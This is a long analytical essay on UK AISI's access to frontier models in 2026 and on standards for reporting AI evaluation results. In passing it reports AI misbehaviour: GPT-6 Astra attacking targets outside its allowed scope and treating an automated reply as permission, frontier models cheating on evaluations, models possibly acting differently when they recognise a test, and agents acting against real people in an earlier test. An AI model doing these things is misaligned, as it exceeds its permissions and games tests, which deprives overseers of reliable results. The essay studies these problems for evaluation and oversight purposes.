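The official confirmation came in a letter from de Zoete to Byrne, the chair of the Business and Trade Committee. On 7 September Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, pressed de Zoete for a meeting and asked for a response by 15 September. Byrne wanted evidence for an inquiry into AI and the workforce and did not mention Mythos 5.1. De Zoete mentioned it in his letter, sent the same month, which newspapers have quoted without giving its date. He wrote that Anthropic had made clear that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model". He added that UK AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release and could still test models that represent "industry-wide capability jumps".

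De Zoete's letter is the most useful official document in the dispute because it names a model that the institute did not have, but he was relaying what Anthropic had told people. The quoted passages don't show whether UK AISI had asked for the model, or whether the company or the US government had decided to withhold it.

On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. By 25 September Politico had reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold their newest models from UK AISI until US authorities had tested them. The fullest summary of Politico's report, enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, cites two unnamed sources, a senior administration official and a person with knowledge of the matter, who said the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director.

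A British official, also unnamed, confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg, whose story Business Standard published as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. OpenAI and Anthropic declined to comment. The British government said the institute "continues to work closely" with the US government and both developers.

Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that the American official told Politico the US wanted to make sure its systems were secure before partners received them, and that this had been its policy "with every new frontier model". But UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before release only weeks earlier. Both accounts could be true if American testers had gone first, though the official is not quoted as saying so.

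Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, and the Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), both described the White House's request as one for a delay, while ITPro opened its article by saying that the institute "won't be granted access". Testers might still finish before release if the delay were short, and the developer could then fix what they found, but after a longer delay any result they published would be about a model already in use. Mint inferred that Anthropic had followed the request when it withheld Mythos 5.1. That is possible, but the model came out more than three weeks before Politico's story, and the reports don't date the request.

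Outsiders can't easily check whether a prior American review was routine. In August, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), citing three unnamed sources, reported that only participating companies would see the US government's procedure for evaluating advanced models. Allied governments would not have access to it.

On 11 October Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, cited a Telegraph report that the White House had reversed its decision to block British testers. The next day Narayan confirmed at Imperial College London that the institute was evaluating "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon". He said the government had spent weeks talking to the US government and the developers "to retain access", according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*.

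Narayan's one example, Gemini 4 Argon, did not show that the disputed access had returned, because it is a Google model and the reported White House request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. He did not list the other models under test. When journalists asked about access, he spoke about future access, saying he was "very confident" that "we will be able to test the latest generation of models". The Indian Express noted that ministers had never confirmed that the institute had lost access beyond Mythos 5.1.

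Named people and organisations have confirmed that no organisation outside the US had Mythos 5.1 when it was released, and that UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before release and was testing Gemini 4 Argon on 12 October. Reports of the White House request, the reason for it and its reversal all rely on unnamed sources. The request very probably happened, since officials of both governments described it and Narayan later spoke of working to retain access, which would have been odd if nothing had threatened that access. The reversal is less certain, and ministers had no need to confirm it because none had announced a block.

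### What silence about a model can mean

In January 2026 an MP asked whether UK AISI had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release, as it had received Gemini 3 from Google DeepMind. Narayan replied in writing that the government "does not give a running commentary" on models being tested or on access to models, citing commercial and security sensitivities. He added that the institute aims to publish results where possible.

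Under that policy, an institute's silence about a model has at least three explanations. The institute may not have tested the model. It may have tested it but have no result fit to publish, for instance because it had too little time or the tests were inconclusive. Or it may have a clear result and have withheld it. A reader deciding whether to trust the model would draw a different conclusion in each case, but can't tell from the silence which one applies.

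The government has not kept strictly to the policy either. Ministers named Mythos and Fable in June and Gemini 4 Argon in October, all models the institute had obtained. Of the models in this record that the institute was refused, officials have named only Mythos 5.1, and de Zoete named it after the press had reported it. If officials volunteer the names of models the institute obtained but discuss refusals only when asked, the public record will make access look better than it is.

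The table shows what a reader could find out about recent models by late November 2026. The last column is based on the titles and summaries in UK AISI's list of posts, so "none" does not rule out a result in a system card or a pooled report.

| Model | Did UK AISI have access? | Who says so | Post naming the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Yes, in April | UK AISI; The New York Times | Yes, on cyber capabilities |
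| Claude Fable 5 | Yes, before release | Minister in the Lords | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Yes, before release | De Zoete | Yes, on 28 September |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | No, at its release | De Zoete, citing Anthropic | None |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Not established | Unnamed sources report a request to withhold | None |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Yes, under test on 12 October | Narayan | None |

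Fable 5, Mythos 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon have the same entry in the last column, although the institute's access to them differed. It had access to Fable 5, did not have access to Mythos 5.1 at release, and was still testing Gemini 4 Argon six weeks before release. No title or summary in the list names a Gemini model, although Google DeepMind has been submitting its models since 2023. A reader who assumed that the institute posts about every developer whose models it tests would wrongly conclude that it had never tested a model from Google DeepMind, one of the world's largest developers.

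Exact version names also matter. According to Kelly, UK AISI received Mythos 5 in April, but the institute's own post calls that model Claude Mythos Preview. A reader who goes by the name "Mythos" alone could take findings about the April model as clearance for the one that the institute did not receive in September.

Unreported refusals can also distort an institute's published results. Suppose a developer releases four models in a year and submits two, and the institute finds no serious problem in either. The institute can truthfully report that it found no serious problem in any model it tested from that developer. Readers who don't know about the other two will take this as a clean record for the year. If the developer chose which models to submit, it may have held back the ones it expected to do badly. Publishing a refusal would also cause the developer some embarrassment, which is one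 of the few sanctions available to an institute with no legal power to demand a model.

An institute that publishes a developer's refusal to give it access risks losing future access, just as it does when it publishes a harsh report. It also can't reveal that an unannounced model exists, and commercial confidentiality sometimes limits what it can say. Most of these objections to disclosure weaken once the model is on sale, because its existence is then public and the institute would disclose only whether it had been able to test the model.

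The word "refused" may also lead readers to blame the wrong party. If the White House did ask Anthropic to hold back a model, the company was responding to its own government. A safer entry is "not provided", followed by the reason given and the name of whoever gave it.

An institute could publish a short access list every six months, covering the major models its partner developers had released in that period. For each model, the institute would record whether it had asked for access, whether it received the model before release, after release or not at all, and whether the safeguards had been reduced. In a final column, it would state where the results are, that it has results it is not publishing, or that the tests produced none. In September, UK AISI could have used what de Zoete told Byrne to fill in the row for Mythos 5.1, except for whether it had asked for access.

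## Standards for reporting test results

Between August 2025 and August 2026, the Network, NIST and a group of outside researchers published guidance on how to test AI models and report the results. UK AISI and CAISI helped to write much of it. All of it is voluntary, and most of it is written for developers or independent testing organisations. It is still a fair standard for an institute's own reports, because an institute that tells other testers to publish their margins of error should publish its own.

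### The published guidance

The Network's members discussed good practice in San Diego in December 2025, and UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* listed eight points of agreement in February 2026. Five are mainly about testing. Evaluators should decide what they are testing for before they start, fit the set-up to that purpose, check the quality of their results, make sure the results are robust and hold outside the test, and consider different languages and cultures. The other three are about reporting. Evaluators should explain their methods well enough for others to replicate the results, describe each evaluation separately, and make the main findings clear to non-specialists.

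The members also listed five unsettled questions, including what information evaluators should share and how flexible a report template should be. NIST, whose centre hosted the meeting, called the result a "preliminary consensus". An institute that withholds part of its method can therefore say that the members have not settled what evaluators should share, even though they agreed in principle on replication.

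In July 2026 the Network (NAAIMES) completed a more detailed guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), on tests that software grades, often with a second language model as the judge. It advises evaluators to, for example, record the model version and all the settings, keep complete logs, run several attempts at each question and report a measure of uncertainty. The guide is for independent evaluators and, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), for organisations that assess models for governments, as the institutes do.

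But much of what institutes do is outside the guide's scope. The guide excludes tests of safeguards, how a model tends to behave, how much it helps people, and agents (AI systems that plan, use tools and carry out tasks over many steps). It also doesn't cover how to interpret results, and it is written for evaluators using an existing test, whereas UK AISI builds many of its own. The Network notes that many of the guide's practices also apply to agents, but a British report on an agent's hacking ability is still formally outside its scope.

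For detail, the Network repeatedly refers evaluators to NIST AI 800-2, which was still a draft when the guide appeared. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, CAISI released AI 800-2 in January 2026 for voluntary use by technical staff at organisations that develop, deploy or test AI. It covers choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. A newer NIST draft, AI 200-2, covers test design. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes it as a four-stage method for organisations that want to build their own assessments. Comments closed on 6 October.

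NIST AI 800-3, a statistics document that CAISI and NIST's Information Technology Laboratory published in February 2026, distinguishes two things a percentage score can mean. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* summarises the distinction. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the questions in the test. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the larger population of similar questions, and it is less certain because the test contains only a sample of them. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. NIST wants evaluators to say which accuracy they are estimating and to disclose their assumptions.

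A common method is to average a model's scores on all *n* questions and calculate the standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the scores by √*n*. According to NIST, the resulting interval is valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy. NIST's alternative, a generalized linear mixed model, estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty together. It produces narrower intervals but depends on more assumptions. It also shows differences that an average doesn't. In NIST's data, a group of models averaged about 83 percent on both a set of word problems about tables and a set of logic questions. The models were more consistent when repeating the same table problem than the same logic question, but their performance varied more across the table problems.

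The most detailed standard for reports comes from outside government. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes 28 criteria for reporting the results of chemical and biological benchmarks. Its authors came mostly from research and testing organisations, such as METR and SecureBio, and consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. A report earns one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for partial compliance. Information counts only if it is in the report itself, so a human baseline published only in a separate paper earns nothing. The criteria also cover how testers interpret results. For example, a report should state what score would be evidence for or against a dangerous capability, and whether the testers chose that score in advance.

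McCaslin and colleagues wrote STREAM for developers, although they note that institutes publish the same kind of report. STREAM covers only the quality of reporting, so a report on a badly flawed test can earn full marks if it gives readers enough information to see the flaws.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), is the Canadian institute's companion to the Network's guide. It applies to every kind of evaluator, including government agencies, and adds a requirement to disclose conflicts of interest, which technical standards often omit.

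### A checklist for a test report

The guidance overlaps enough to combine into one list of twelve items. The item on compute comes mainly from UK AISI's summer 2026 post, *More compute, more capability*. The last column gives the main basis for each item, though the items are reworded to apply to institutes.

| Item | What the report should state | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model version | Name, version and the provider that ran it | NAAIMES |
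| Access and safeguards | Whether testing came before release, what the developer supplied, and which safeguards were active | McCaslin and colleagues |
| Task set and its size | What the tasks measure, how many the testers used and out of how many | McCaslin and colleagues |
| Number of attempts | Attempts at each task and how the testers combined them | NAAIMES |
| Compute budget | The cap, any limit on time or turns, and whether scores were still rising | UK AISI |
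| Effort to draw out full ability | Prompts, tools and settings tried, and on which questions | NAAIMES |
| Human baseline | Who the people were and how they scored, or why there is no baseline | McCaslin and colleagues |
| Scoring and cheating | Who or what graded the answers, and how the testers looked for cheating and counted it | NAAIMES |
| Uncertainty | An interval for each main score, and what it covers | NIST |
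| Comparison models | Their versions, and whether they had the same conditions | NAAIMES |
| Conflicts of interest | Every relationship with the developer | ISED |
| What was left out | Tests, results and details omitted, with reasons | ISED |

### Model, tasks and attempts

The version and provider matter because the same model can perform differently depending on who runs it. Providers may limit how much text the model can handle at once or store its parameters less precisely to save money. NAAIMES warns that such changes can be hard to detect from overall scores.

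Readers need to know which safeguards were active during testing. McCaslin and colleagues point out that a model tested only with its safeguards on can look less dangerous than it will be once users bypass them.

The fewer tasks a test has, the further its score could be off by chance. The best score on DualChem was about 67 percent. If its 600 questions are a random sample of similar ones and the model answered each once, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points either way. With 100 questions, it would be about 9 points. How the testers chose the questions also matters, since an unusually difficult selection will make any model look weak.

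The number of attempts can change a result even more. If a model solves a task in 20 percent of its attempts, and each attempt is independent, the chance that it succeeds at least once in ten is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent. Testers could truthfully report either figure. The 89 percent figure is more relevant to an attacker who can keep trying, and the 20 percent figure is more relevant to a business that needs the right answer the first time.

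### Compute caps

Language models process text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. An agent can use millions of them on a difficult task as it plans, runs commands and corrects its mistakes. Testers usually set a fixed cap on the number it can use. UK AISI ran models with much higher caps to find out which abilities tests with the usual caps had missed.

A model's "80% time horizon" on narrow hacking tasks is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person would need, at which the model has an 80 percent chance of success. For the most capable models, the estimated horizon was roughly 2 hours with a cap of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with a cap of 50 million. The choice of cap would therefore determine whether the result reassured or alarmed a reader worried about AI that can do a full day's work for a hacker.

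A cap on tokens cuts off the longest tasks first, because longer tasks need more tokens. In data from 78 hacking tasks and 211 software tasks, the minimum number of tokens that any agent needed rose with the time the task would take a person. A failure under a cap may therefore only mean that the agent ran out of tokens. UK AISI's simulated attack "The Last Ones" would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

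Caps also distort comparisons over time, because newer models gain more from extra compute. For models released over the previous year, the growth in time horizons was about 60 percent steeper with the higher cap. An institute that kept the same low cap for years would therefore understate how fast models were improving.

A higher cap does not always raise scores. On HealthBench, a healthcare test, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. Large runs are also expensive, and a low cap may be a realistic estimate of what an ordinary user would spend. UK AISI is trying to find the smallest budget that gives an informative result. Until it does, an institute that can test at only one budget should publish the cap and say whether scores were still rising when the agent reached it. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds that limits on running time or the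 number of turns can make scores appear to level off, so a report should include those limits too.

### Effort, baselines and scoring

Testers can often improve a model's performance by rewording the instructions, supplying tools or letting it reason for longer. Specialists call this elicitation, and testers who do too little of it will underestimate the model. They risk overestimating it if they adjust their prompts on the same questions they use for the final score. NAAIMES calls this "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" and suggests dividing the questions into separate groups: two to five questions for exploring, 70 to 80 percent of the set for refining the approach, and 20 to 30 percent for the final score.

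This precaution makes the final score less precise. On a 100-question test, the score would depend on only 20 to 30 questions, so a score of 67 percent would have a margin of error of about 17 to 21 points either way. The Network presents the percentages as a rule of thumb and notes that a large test can use a smaller share for tuning. Readers need to know how many questions the published score is based on.

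A human baseline helps readers interpret a model's score, but only if the report describes the people who took the test. A model that beats undergraduates may still be far behind a specialist. In an invented example, McCaslin and colleagues set the undergraduate score on a multiple-choice laboratory test at 60 percent. They treat a model score below that as strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level skill, but a score above it as only minor evidence of such skill, because answering the questions is easier than helping with real laboratory work.

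When a language model grades the answers, it can make the same mistake hundreds of times, so testers should compare a sample of its grades with human ones and publish the level of agreement. The model under test may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. NAAIMES wants evaluators to report any case in which a model's output states that it is being tested, but warns that a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

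Cheating can raise a score. CAISI reviewed its records of Cybench, a set of 40 hacking tasks, and NIST reported three cases in which OpenAI's GPT-5 had solved a task by finding a solution online. Three tasks out of 40 could raise a score by up to 7.5 percentage points. In July 2026 UK AISI announced that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If a report on a similar test doesn't mention cheating, the testers most likely didn't look for it or didn't report it. Testers should also state whether they counted a dishonest solution as a failure, excluded the task or ran it again, because each choice gives a different score.

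### Uncertainty, comparisons and interests

ISED illustrates uncertainty with a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 74 to 89 percent. The same kind of calculation gives an interval of about 79 to 92 percent for a second model that answers 87 correctly. The intervals overlap so much that the test may give no good reason to prefer either model. A headline that ranked them would be misleading even if both scores were accurate.

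Comparisons also depend on whether the models were tested under the same conditions. NAAIMES recommends grading every model in the same way but allows different prompts when the aim is to find each model's best performance. This is sensible because a prompt that works well for one model may work poorly for another. But the report has to disclose that the prompts differed, or readers will assume that the testers put the same effort into every model. A report that compares an institute's own result with a score from a developer's system card also needs to warn readers that the testing conditions may have differed.

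A government institute's test report should list possible conflicts of interest, which are easy to overlook because the institute isn't selling anything. They can arise from its dependence on developers for access, its joint research and its recruitment from AI companies. These don't make a result wrong, but knowing about them helps readers decide how much independent confirmation to look for.

An institute may have good reasons to leave details out of a report. McCaslin and colleagues do not penalise a developer for withholding a dangerous detail if it has shared the detail with an independent party, such as an institute, and that party provides a statement about it for the report. An institute cannot act as the independent party for its own report, but another member of the Network could.

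Readers would struggle to detect a test that an institute ran but never mentioned. The NAAIMES glossary describes preregistration as best practice. Preregistration means agreeing on the experiments and drafting the report before the model arrives. If the institute later published its plan, anyone could see which planned tests were missing from the results.

### The joint testing exercises

The Network's members have also worked on their methods by testing models together. The European Commission says the members held exercises in San Francisco in November 2024 and Paris in February 2025, and published the results of a third alongside a meeting in Vancouver in July 2025.

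The third exercise tested agents for fraud, cybersecurity threats and leaks of sensitive information. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* lists participants from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK, but none from the United States. The UK, Singapore and Japan led the work, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025).

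The purpose of the exercise was to agree on how to test agents. The members first published a blog post and, later that year, a full evaluation report, NAAIMES's *International Joint Testing Exercise* (2025). Singapore AISI describes the report as a closer look at the exercise's methods and findings, and a step towards a common approach to testing models in several languages.

Agents remained difficult to grade. Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) later ran their own exercise on data leaks, which covered 12 routine office and web tasks and five categories of risk. They noted that human and automated graders may disagree because they understand a task and its context differently. For example, sending a file may be harmless if the recipient works for the same organisation but a serious leak otherwise. A percentage of "safe" runs therefore means little unless the report explains what the graders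 counted as a leak.

The joint work on agents has not yet produced agreed rules. A year after the third exercise, the Network left agents out of its first guide because they raise additional problems, such as how reliable they are and how the software around them is designed. The AI Security Institute wrote in July 2026 that the members would give agents particular attention next.

### Whether institutes follow the guidance

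Institutes follow at least some of these standards. UK AISI now tests frontier models with several compute budgets and says it reports results against those budgets. Earlier, it estimated that time horizons on its hacking tasks were doubling every 4.7 months. It reported this limited test well, disclosing both its cap of 2.5 million tokens and the risk that the cap made it underestimate what models could do. Both UK AISI and CAISI have also published evidence of cheating in their own evaluations, which developers could use to question the institutes' earlier scores.

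No one routinely checks whether members follow the Network's list and guide, and neither document makes anyone responsible for doing so. The members have not agreed on how flexible a report template should be, although ISED recommends one from CAISI as an example. Outside researchers have started to check developers' reports. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three of them against STREAM, and institutes' reports could be checked in the same way.

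A reader can score a report in a simplified way by checking it against the twelve items above, using STREAM's scale of one point, half a point or none. The total should not be the only consideration, because the items are not equally important. A report that omits its comparison models is less useful, but one that omits the model version or the state of the safeguards may be impossible to interpret. An omission that the report explains also deserves more credit than one that readers have to discover for themselves.

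## Reporting tests of a named model

UK AISI has reported its tests of individual models in three different ways. In May 2024 it identified the models by colour instead of by name. Later that year it and its US counterpart published long technical reports on two named models. Since April 2026 it has mostly published short posts, each about one kind of risk, usually hacking. The first of these posts appeared within a week of the model's announcement but contained much less about the test conditions than the 2024 reports.

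### Results with the names removed

UK AISI (2024) published its first test results in *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI*. It tested five publicly available language models, which it called Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow.

Apart from the missing names, the post was fairly thorough. The testers gave the models 95 public hacking challenges, most of them aimed at high school students, and wrote 10 more that could not have been in any model's training data. They also asked over 600 private science questions and compared the answers with those of human experts, who could search the web and had up to an hour for each question. A language model graded the answers, and UK AISI published how closely the model's grades matched those of human graders. This grader almost never passed an answer that people had failed, but it was less reliable on partly correct answers. Its agreement with human graders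 was 0.52, compared with 0.8 between human graders, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Each model kept the same colour name throughout, so readers could follow one model from test to test. Green did slightly worse than the human experts on the science questions. It completed less than 10 percent of the short agent tasks, while Purple and Blue completed 20–40 percent. When testers directly asked it harmful questions from their private set, it complied with up to 28 percent of them. Anyone choosing a chatbot for a school would have wanted to know which company made Green. UK AISI gave each developer the detailed findings on its own model, so Green's developer could fix the problem without its customers hearing of it.

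Outsiders also could not repeat the tests on the same models or compare the results with the developers' claims. Even the number of models is uncertain, because the AI Security Institute wrote in October 2024 that it had reported results for four models, while the May post covers five. The safeguards results left out the Yellow model, which might explain the lower figure.

### The joint reports of late 2024

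UK AISI and US AISI, as CAISI was then called, published the next two reports together, and both named the model tested. The first, in November 2024, covered Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the second, in December, covered OpenAI's o1. In the report on Claude, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) explained that each institute had run its own tests, and that they had worked together on methods and on interpreting the findings. MLex put the word "joint" in quotation marks in its headline, *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024), which seems fair because the institutes ran their tests separately.

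The Claude report has at least 46 pages and covers biology, hacking, software and AI development, and safeguards. The o1 report has about 34 pages and does not cover safeguards. In both reports, the biology results are all American. In the Claude report, the institutes wrote that UK AISI "is not publishing its findings in this domain at this time". Without that statement, readers would not know that British findings exist.

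The American biology tests used LAB-Bench, a public set of questions about practical laboratory research. Without tools, Claude scored well below human experts in every category except reading tables, but with tools it beat them on questions about DNA and protein sequences. If the institute had published only the results from tests without tools, readers would have underestimated the model in that category.

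The US and UK institutes got different results when they compared o1's hacking ability with that of other models. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) reported that o1 solved 45 percent of the American institute's challenges, against 35 percent for the best comparison model. On the easiest British challenges, o1 solved 79 percent and the best comparison model 90 percent, and on the next level both solved 46 percent. A reader who saw only the American figures would have concluded that o1 was the best at hacking of the models tested, which the British figures don't support. Using two independent sets of tasks helps prevent this kind of mistake, but UK AISI's later reports on OpenAI and Anthropic models have mostly had only one.

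Both reports describe "pre-deployment" tests, but they were published after the models' release. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* gives 22 October as that model's release date and was published 28 days later. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* gives 5 December and was published 13 days later. The developers received initial findings before release, but their customers had to wait for the reports.

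The institutes also said in the Claude report that they planned to test the model more extensively after release, where their agreements allowed. No later title or summary in UK AISI's list of posts mentions the model.

### The gap in 2025 and the posts of 2026

For more than eleven months after the o1 report, no title or summary in UK AISI's list named another closed model (one whose parameters the developer keeps private) that the institute had tested. Then a post on 26 November 2025 covered the alignment of three Anthropic models, meaning whether they behave as people intend, including a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5. Totals in the institute's annual reviews show that testing had continued in the meantime. That December, the institute explained in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had so far shared its results mainly within government and with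 AI companies.

UK AISI published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* in April 2026, six days after Anthropic announced the model. The post is roughly 1,000 words long and covers only hacking. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73 percent of expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network.

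Anthropic had described its Mythos model as dangerous, and some people suspected the company of exaggerating. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* compiled the public evidence on whether it had. A test by a body that doesn't sell the model is valuable in such a dispute, but only if the report names the model.

UK AISI reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by 30 April. Willison (2026) noted that the institute had found it comparable to Mythos and that, unlike Mythos, it was already generally available. Because both models were named, Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* could point out that several developers' models might be getting better at hacking at about the same time.

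The September post on GPT-6 Astra covered the model's behaviour in a simulated security test, in which UK AISI recorded whether it attacked targets outside the test's scope. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), it completed an out-of-scope attack on the software supply chain in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. Astra still did so occasionally after the testers rewrote the instructions to say that only listed, local systems were in scope. It often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. UK AISI considered the main limitation to be that the model may have noticed it was in a simulation and behaved differently.

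On 1 December 2026, UK AISI published results for GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on a harder simulated network called Zero Energy. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and an infrastructure fault stopped a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol did not succeed in any run.

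The institute disclosed several conditions that made this result less impressive. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the main ones: the testers had disabled the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and one standard Windows protection was off. A configuration error had also given the models more access to internal systems than UK AISI intended. The testers gave the models no internet access, which matters because AISI's *Incident Report* had disclosed that agents in an earlier test acted against real people and organisations.

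Journalists can still choose the most dramatic number. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had solved the test in 5 hours and 18 minutes for about $50. Help Net Security reported the median run, which took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The shorter time presumably comes from one of the fastest runs. An institute can reduce this risk by putting the median in the first paragraph of its announcement.

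The table compares these reports. Length is approximate and, where the entry is "web post", the sources give no reliable figure.

| Report | Models | Domains | Length | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Five, identified by colour | Hacking, chemistry and biology, agents, safeguards | 14 printed pages | After release |
| November 2024, joint | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | Biology, hacking, software and AI development, safeguards | At least 46 pages | 28 days after release |
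| December 2024, joint | o1 | Biology, hacking, software and AI development | 34 pages | 13 days after release |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Hacking | 1,000 words | 6 days after announcement |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Hacking | Web post | After release, by 30 April |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Unsanctioned attacks in a simulation | Web post | 25 days after the system card |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra | Hacking | Technical report | About two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra's release |

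UK AISI published on Mythos Preview in six days, and a narrower scope may have helped. The GPT-6 Astra post took 25 days even though it covered only one question, so the time an institute needs probably also depends on things like how new the test is and who has to approve the text.

A report on one domain does not describe the whole model. The April post, for example, gives no information about Mythos Preview's knowledge of biology.

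### Two reports against the checklist

The table below checks the o1 report and the Mythos Preview post against the twelve-item checklist from the guidance on reporting standards. It uses only the hacking part of the o1 report because the post covers only hacking.

| Item | o1 report, December 2024 | Mythos Preview post, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model version | "A version of o1"; no identifier | Name and announcement date; no identifier |
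| Access and safeguards | Before release, without the full set of safeguards; number of days not given | Not stated |
| Task set and its size | 40 public challenges (US); 47 challenges, 32 of them private (UK) | Number of challenges not given; two simulated attacks, one with 32 steps |
| Number of attempts | Ten per challenge (US), scored both as an average and as any success in ten | Five per challenge, averaged; ten at the 32-step attack |
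| Compute budget | 100 messages (US), with the share solved after each number of messages | 2.5 million or 50 million tokens for challenges and 100 million for simulated attacks; scores still rising |
| Effort to draw out full ability | Tools listed; testers adapted their software to o1's faults after trial runs | Not described |
| Human baseline | Time the first human team took on each challenge (US); no human success rate | Estimate of 20 hours for the 32-step attack |
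| Scoring and cheating | Model must submit a hidden string; experts reviewed transcripts, with no mention of cheating | Hidden strings and steps completed; no mention of cheating |
| Uncertainty | One standard error either way, and a warning about what it excludes | Range from worst to best run on the 32-step attack; no interval for the 73 percent |
| Comparison models | Four, with versions, and a warning that the set-up may favour some | Named, with runs and token budgets |
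| Conflicts of interest | No section on them; initial findings went to OpenAI before release | Not mentioned |
| What was left out | No reason in the introduction for the lack of safeguards tests | Not stated whether UK AISI tested other domains |

The o1 report does better than the Mythos Preview post on most items, as expected given its 34 pages, but the post does better on compute. In the post, UK AISI gave its caps in tokens and warned that the model was still improving at 100 million, so readers know the result is closer to a minimum than a maximum. The o1 report limits the number of messages instead. Messages vary in length, so its budget is hard to compare with others.

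The most serious omission in the April post is whether the model's safeguards were on during testing. A company reading that Mythos Preview can attack a weakly defended network needs to know whether an ordinary customer could get it to do so. Months later, in its incident report, UK AISI explained that it tests models with some safety filters disabled. The April post also left out that UK AISI had tested the model before release, which it disclosed the following month. One sentence would have fixed each omission, and in December UK AISI did disclose that it had disabled the safeguards.

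Without the number of expert-level challenges, readers cannot calculate the margin of error for the 73 percent figure. With 30 challenges, it could be as much as 16 points either way. With 100, it would be at most 9. UK AISI links to a paper with more detail on the simulated attack, but a separate paper does not count under STREAM.

Neither document mentions whether the testers looked for cheating. All five models in UK AISI's later study of cheating tried to get round the rules, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

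The o1 report treats uncertainty more carefully, but readers have to do some arithmetic to interpret it. Its error bars extend one standard error either side of the score. For o1's 45 percent on 40 challenges, that is about 8 points, so a 95 percent margin would be about 16. The 10-point lead over the best comparison model is a difference of four challenges, 18 against 14. Even if o1 solved all 14 challenges that the other model did, plus four more, a difference at least that lopsided would arise by chance about one time in eight between equally able models.

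### Three successes in ten, then six

"The Last Ones" has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. In April 2026, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of its 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

UK AISI then received a later version, or checkpoint, of the same model. In May, the institute reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that this version had completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, while GPT-5.5 had completed it in 3 of 10. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, wrote that Mythos "appears to have gained new capabilities".

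Ten attempts are a small sample, so the observed rate could be some way from the model's true rate, meaning the share it would complete over a very large number of attempts. The Wilson interval is a standard way to estimate the range, and it works better with small samples than the usual "plus or minus" formula. With *p* as the observed success rate, *n* as the number of attempts and *z* as 1.96 for 95 percent confidence, the interval is:

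(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 3 successes in 10, *p* is 0.3 and the formula gives 0.356 ± 0.248, or about 11 to 60 percent. For 6 in 10 it gives 0.572 ± 0.260, or about 31 to 83 percent.

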